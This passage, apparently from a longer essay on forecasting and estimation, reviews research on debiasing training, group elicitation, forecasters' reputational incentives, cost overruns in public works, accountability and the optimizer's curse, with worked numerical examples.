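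This is better evidence than a test at the end of a training session, because the students had no cue to be careful. But the timetable, rather than a random draw, determined who trained first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study shows that training can carry over to a different task in a different setting. However, the task was a classroom case with a known best answer, so the result may not extend to a company's own investment decisions.

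*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), a literature review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, found only 12 adequate studies that followed people for at least two weeks after training to reduce cognitive bias or tested them in a new context. All 12 examined whether the effect lasted, and most found that training with games still helped after the interval. Only one examined whether the effect transferred to another context, and it found some signs of transfer. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training would substantially improve decisions in real life.

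Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025), in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, tested a debiasing workshop on software architects using real systems. The main experiment had eight pairs of practitioners who had built a system together at their company, and eight pairs of students who had done so on a course. One member of each pair, chosen at random, attended the workshop, which lasted about an hour and included personal feedback. After a break long enough for a meal, both members separately looked for ways to improve their system while thinking aloud. Because both members of a pair discussed the same system, differences between systems could not distort the comparison between those who attended the workshop and those who did not.

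The researchers counted signs of bias in the transcripts. People who had attended the workshop showed significantly less optimism and significantly less anchoring, which here meant clinging to the first solution they thought of. Confirmation bias also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance. Practitioners were more biased than students before the workshop, and it reduced their bias more. Borowa and colleagues suspect that the practitioners were attached to systems they had built at work. If so, a laboratory test on an unfamiliar system would understate their bias, the reverse of what happened with the basketball experts.

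This measure could overstate the workshop's effect, though. The workshop taught people to list several solutions and discuss drawbacks, and someone who does this aloud will sound less biased even if they choose the same design. Nobody checked whether the trained architects' proposals were better. The test also took place on the same day as the workshop, so the effect might have worn off within a week.

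The strongest evidence that training improves forecasts of real events still comes from the Good Judgment Project. But its forecasters regularly answered questions that resolved within months, so they had many more chances to practise than someone who makes one long-range forecast a year.

Companies can also change what estimators read, without training them. Jørgensen proposes that someone else prepare a version of the specification without the misleading material, and that anyone who knows the client's preferred figure stay out of the estimation. The estimators see the withheld material only after they have committed to a number, and need a very good argument to change it. If the estimate is above the budget, the company removes features rather than lowering the estimate. This would work for deadlines as well as budgets, because the estimators could work out the total hours before learning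 how soon the client wants the system. In the 46-company experiment, the median estimate was 72 hours higher among companies that never saw the three-week schedule than among those that did.

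## How teams, incentives and project selection change forecasts

Most experiments on judgement test people one at a time, and participants gain nothing by giving a particular answer. Jørgensen and Grimstad told the 46 companies in their study that a low estimate could not win them a contract. At work, people discuss their estimates with colleagues, want their own project to go ahead, and learn the results only of projects that managers choose. Any of these conditions can change the size of an error, and some can reverse its direction.

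### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose a project will cost 100 and estimators say 80 on average, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 30. If a manager averages *n* estimates, the typical error is

√(bias² + noise²/*n*) = √(20² + 30²/*n*).

The error is 36 for one estimator, 22 for the average of ten and 20 for the average of a hundred. Averaging ten estimates removes most of the error that averaging can remove, and adding more people cannot bring the total below 20. A large team can also look more reliable than it is, because a second team of a hundred would give almost the same wrong answer.

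Averaging also gives too much weight to what everyone already knows, as Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) show in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. Suppose a well-known report predicts growth of 2%, the true figure is 4%, and each forecaster also has private evidence that is as reliable as the report. Each forecaster sensibly goes halfway between the report and the private evidence, so the average forecast is about 3%, however many forecasters there are. Pooling the private evidence of a hundred forecasters would give a figure very close to 4%. This is probably one reason the Good Judgment Project gained so much by making its average forecasts more extreme.

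### Discussion, dominance and conformity

People who discuss a forecast can pool their private evidence, but their judgements become somewhat less independent. A dominant colleague can sway the rest, and members who dislike conflict may keep their doubts to themselves. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that groups trying to reach a consensus can also polarise, which makes them overconfident and can magnify individual members' wishful thinking. Overconfidence tends to be higher in free-form discussion than in structured formats.

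Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, set out what a discussion might do to experts' estimates:

| | Ranges become narrower | Ranges become wider |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates move closer together | Groupthink | Better shared understanding, with more doubt |
| Best estimates move further apart | Polarisation | Loss of confidence |

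They then compared experts' answers before and after a workshop on two bays in New Zealand. The experts knew about fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation or biodiversity there. In individual interviews, they rated how much harm various threats would do over the next five years, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (complete loss). They gave a best estimate and a range in which they had to be at least 50% confident. At the workshop, facilitators showed them the combined results and asked them to defend their views. Each expert then answered again privately.

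Fourteen experts answered both times. Their best estimates moved 0.04 to 0.08 closer to the group's average, depending on the subject, while their ranges widened by 0.09 to 0.16. This fits the top right cell of the table, the most favourable outcome.

Part of the agreement came from clearer language. Before the workshop, different experts had named farming, forestry and land clearing as threats, but many of them meant the same thing, the sediment these activities wash into the sea. Averaging their answers could not have revealed this. Recreation experts also added sediment to their main threats after hearing from the fisheries and biodiversity experts, either because they had learned something or because they deferred to the others.

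The evidence that the workshop caused these changes is fairly weak. Singh and colleagues had no control group, and they acknowledge that the experts may have changed their estimates because they had more time to think. Seeing the combined results could also have anchored the experts and pulled their best estimates together without any discussion. The result for fisheries depends on seven ranges from two people. Nobody knows the true level of harm, so the study cannot show that the wider ranges were better calibrated.

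Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a protocol from a nuclear safety study, designed to keep the benefits of discussion without the conformity. The experts discussed the problem, studied it separately, and met again to compare methods but not probabilities. An analyst then questioned each expert individually, showed everyone the results, and let them revise. The final answer was an average, so nobody had to agree. IDEA's discussion round works on a similar principle.

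### Forecasting to protect a reputation or win a contest

A forecaster who wants to look well informed can have a reason to misreport, even if they don't care how the forecast is used. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain why in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose the consensus for growth is 2%, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence that points to 6%. The honest forecast is 4%. Clients who assume the forecast is honest can infer that the private evidence pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of 4%, and so expects that evidence to look two points too high. If the forecast were 3%, clients would infer that the evidence pointed to 4%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects, so a forecast closer to the consensus makes the forecaster look better informed.

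Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecasts at face value. In the model, they can then learn from a forecast whether the forecaster's private evidence is above or below the consensus, but not by how much. The forecasts are no longer biased, but they contain less information.

A contest that rewards only the best forecast has the opposite effect. Someone who stays near the consensus and turns out to be right shares the credit with many others, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. Satopää and colleagues suspected something similar when superforecasters gave overly extreme probabilities just before questions closed.

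Deep uncertainty could make forecasters either less or more likely to repeat the consensus. The model predicts that they will report honestly when there is no consensus to repeat. In a laboratory test reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people did report more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but their evaluators soon saw the outcome. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who care only about their reputation will repeat the consensus if nobody can ever check their forecasts. An expert asked about 2050 is close to that situation, especially if a well-known official projection already exists.

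Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth, published in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004, to estimate which motive dominates. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the optimal 0.13. A contest would produce this overweighting, but the researchers acknowledge that forecasters' overconfidence in their private information would too.

Comparing signed and anonymous forecasts should show whether forecasts are spread out because of overconfidence or a desire for fame, since nobody can become famous from an anonymous forecast. Forecasts in an anonymous survey were more spread out than the signed ones, which seems to favour overconfidence. However, industry experts say forecasters often submit the same figures to both.

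A better test changes the incentive but keeps the same forecasters. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Hong and Kacperczyk did this using mergers between brokerage firms, which reduce the number of analysts competing to cover a company. Analysts' forecasts were more biased when they faced less competition. A merger is unlikely to change how analysts at other firms think, so at least part of their bias must come from incentives.

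### Error or lie in large projects

The largest dispute about motives concerns public works. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation, which they also called lying, best explained the underestimates.

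The main rival explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a plan's costs, duration and risks and to overestimate its benefits. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost. But the planning fallacy also produces errors in one direction, so this argument counts only against random error. They also argued that honest forecasters would have improved with experience. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) recounts Kahneman and Lovallo's reply that people often fail to learn from their own and others' mistakes. The finance chiefs' forecasts support this reply, because their ranges for the stock market stayed too narrow for years although the chiefs had nothing to gain from narrow ranges.

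There is also some direct evidence of deliberate misstatement. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The architect Jean Nouvel said that in three out of four cases in France, the official budget for a building is a political figure with no technical basis. These statements show that misstatement happens, but not how often. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues said they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause of low estimates, and proposed asking large numbers of forecasters and promoters about their intentions.

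Incentives may also help explain why overruns are lower on roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that US states receive most highway money by formula, whereas railway promoters often have to win a vote. Road planners therefore have less to gain from a low estimate. But railways and tunnels are also harder to build, so a fairer test would compare similar roads funded in the two ways.

After discussing the question with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg came to think that cognitive bias and misstatement are both right as explanations. He expects bias to dominate when stakes and political pressure are low, as in most laboratory experiments, and misstatement to dominate in very large projects. If so, an experiment can measure cognitive bias accurately and still miss most of the error in a large railway project's budget.

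Swedish records suggest that projects can also exceed their early estimates without optimism or lying. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) found that cost estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first inclusion in the national plan and the point when it was ready to start. Final costs exceeded that later estimate by only 4%. The national transport agency, which makes the estimates, has no particular reason to understate them because its budget does not depend on individual projects. The most common change in the early estimates was close to zero, but a minority of projects with huge increases raised the average. Planners therefore seem to have estimated the most likely cost rather than the average. If a project has an 80% chance of costing 100 and a 20% chance of costing 300, the most likely cost is 100 but the average is 140. A budget based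 on most likely costs will be too small even if every planner is honest and well informed.

### When accountability helps

Making people answer for their forecasts can make those forecasts better or worse. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend it to counter estimates that favour a preferred option. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their judgement than in which outcome it favours.

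People tend to move towards what they know their audience wants to hear, and to defend a judgement if they have to justify it after committing to it. An engineer who presents a cost estimate to a minister who has already promised the railway is therefore accountable in a way that encourages bias. The Canadian intelligence analysts had to satisfy managers and sceptical clients, and their forecasts were accurate but too cautious. Accountability can thus reduce overconfidence, but it can also turn it into underconfidence.

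### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the project with the highest estimated value tends to lead to disappointment, even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company can choose one of three projects, each worth zero. Its analysts estimate each value independently, with no bias and an error that has a standard deviation of one. The company picks the project with the highest estimate, which on average will be about 0.85 too high. With 30 such projects, it would be about 2 too high.

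The gap shrinks when some projects really are better than others, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit, but it shrinks slowly. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time. The expected disappointment in that case is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 they first reported.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) used this effect to challenge Flyvbjerg's inference in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, and added random errors. A simulated planner then picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30%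 more when it was 50%. Average overruns in 21 real studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection could produce errors of this size without any optimism or lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau do not deny that promoters lie, but they argue that overruns alone do not prove it.

If a company's projects return less than estimated and it responds by demanding higher estimated returns, the average shortfall will grow, because the projects that pass a stricter test tend to be more overestimated. Those projects will still be better on average than the ones it would have picked before. Smith and Winkler suggest moving each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and moving less reliable estimates further. If the true values of similar projects vary about as much as the estimation errors do, each estimate should move halfway to that average. This requires knowing what similar projects are usually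 worth, which people may not agree on under deep uncertainty.

Selection also affects ranges. If analysts give well-calibrated 80% ranges for the three worthless projects, the range for the chosen one will contain its true value only 73% of the time, and almost all the misses will fall below the range. For the Norwegian oil fields, 31% of outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges. Selection can explain some of the low output, but the ranges must also have been too narrow, because 10% of the fields exceeded their high figure. Choosing the best-looking of 11 equally good fields could have reduced the share inside the ranges to 31%, but almost no field would then have exceeded its high figure.

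To tell optimism, misstatement and selection apart, researchers need more than the final costs of the projects that somebody built:

| Evidence | Optimism | Deliberate misstatement | Selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates by the same people for the chosen projects | Also too low | About right | Also too low |
| Official estimates for all candidates, chosen or not | Too low on average | Too low on average | Right on average |
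| New estimates for the chosen projects, by equally skilled people with nothing to gain | Still too low | About right | About right |

Analysts can also use bets to compare what people say with what they believe. Someone who thinks a project is as likely to cost more than 100 as less should be equally willing to bet on either side. Someone who has understated the cost will prefer to bet on an overrun. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts prefer one side when an analyst offers such a bet, even a hypothetical one, and are then easily persuaded to change their estimate. A promoter who suspects that the answer will affect the project's funding may lie about the bet as well.

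### Forecasts that nobody can learn from

A company can correct these errors only if it keeps its forecasts and learns what happened. Eliasson found that Swedish planners often record what they add to a project or remove from it, but rarely how much each change costs. So if the final cost is twice the first estimate, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from poor forecasting and how much from building something larger.

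In the example of the three worthless projects, managers discover that their analysts overestimated the chosen project by 0.85, but never learn that the analysts underestimated a rejected one by the same amount. The managers may conclude that the analysts are optimists and replace them, although the analysts had no bias.

Cancelling projects can hide a real bias in the same way. Suppose a company budgets 100 for each of ten projects. Five are on course to cost 100 and five to cost 200, so the average overrun would be 50%. If the company cancels four of the expensive ones early, the six it completes will overrun by only 17% on average. Cancelling them may well have been the right decision, but the completed projects make the company's forecasts look much better than they were. Swedish planners rarely cancel projects, so their overruns are easier to see.

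Reviews after the event are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable. Reviewers who know that a project failed may blame the forecaster for missing signs that were ambiguous at the time. They may also misremember the forecast, as Tetlock's experts did. Writing down the probability before the decision prevents the memory error but not the misplaced blame. A company can avoid both by asking reviewers to judge the reasoning behind a forecast before they learn the result.

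### One bias in five procedures

How much an individual's bias affects a company's forecast depends on how the company uses the estimates. Suppose a job will cost 100. Estimators who have seen the client's low budget say 90 on average, and those who have not seen it say 100. In both groups, estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of 20.

| Figure the company uses | Average error |
|---|---|
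| One estimate from someone who has seen the budget | 10 too low |
| Average of ten estimates from people who have all seen it | 10 too low |
| Average of ten estimates, only one from someone who has seen it | 1 too low |
| Lowest of ten estimates from people who have all seen it | 41 too low |
| Lowest of ten estimates from people who have not seen it | 31 too low |

Even a perfect laboratory measurement of the budget's ten-point effect would not be enough to predict any of the last three results, because the same effect on individuals can produce different errors in a team's forecast. To predict the team's error, a researcher would also have to know how noisy the estimates are, who has seen the budget, and how the company chooses the figure it uses.
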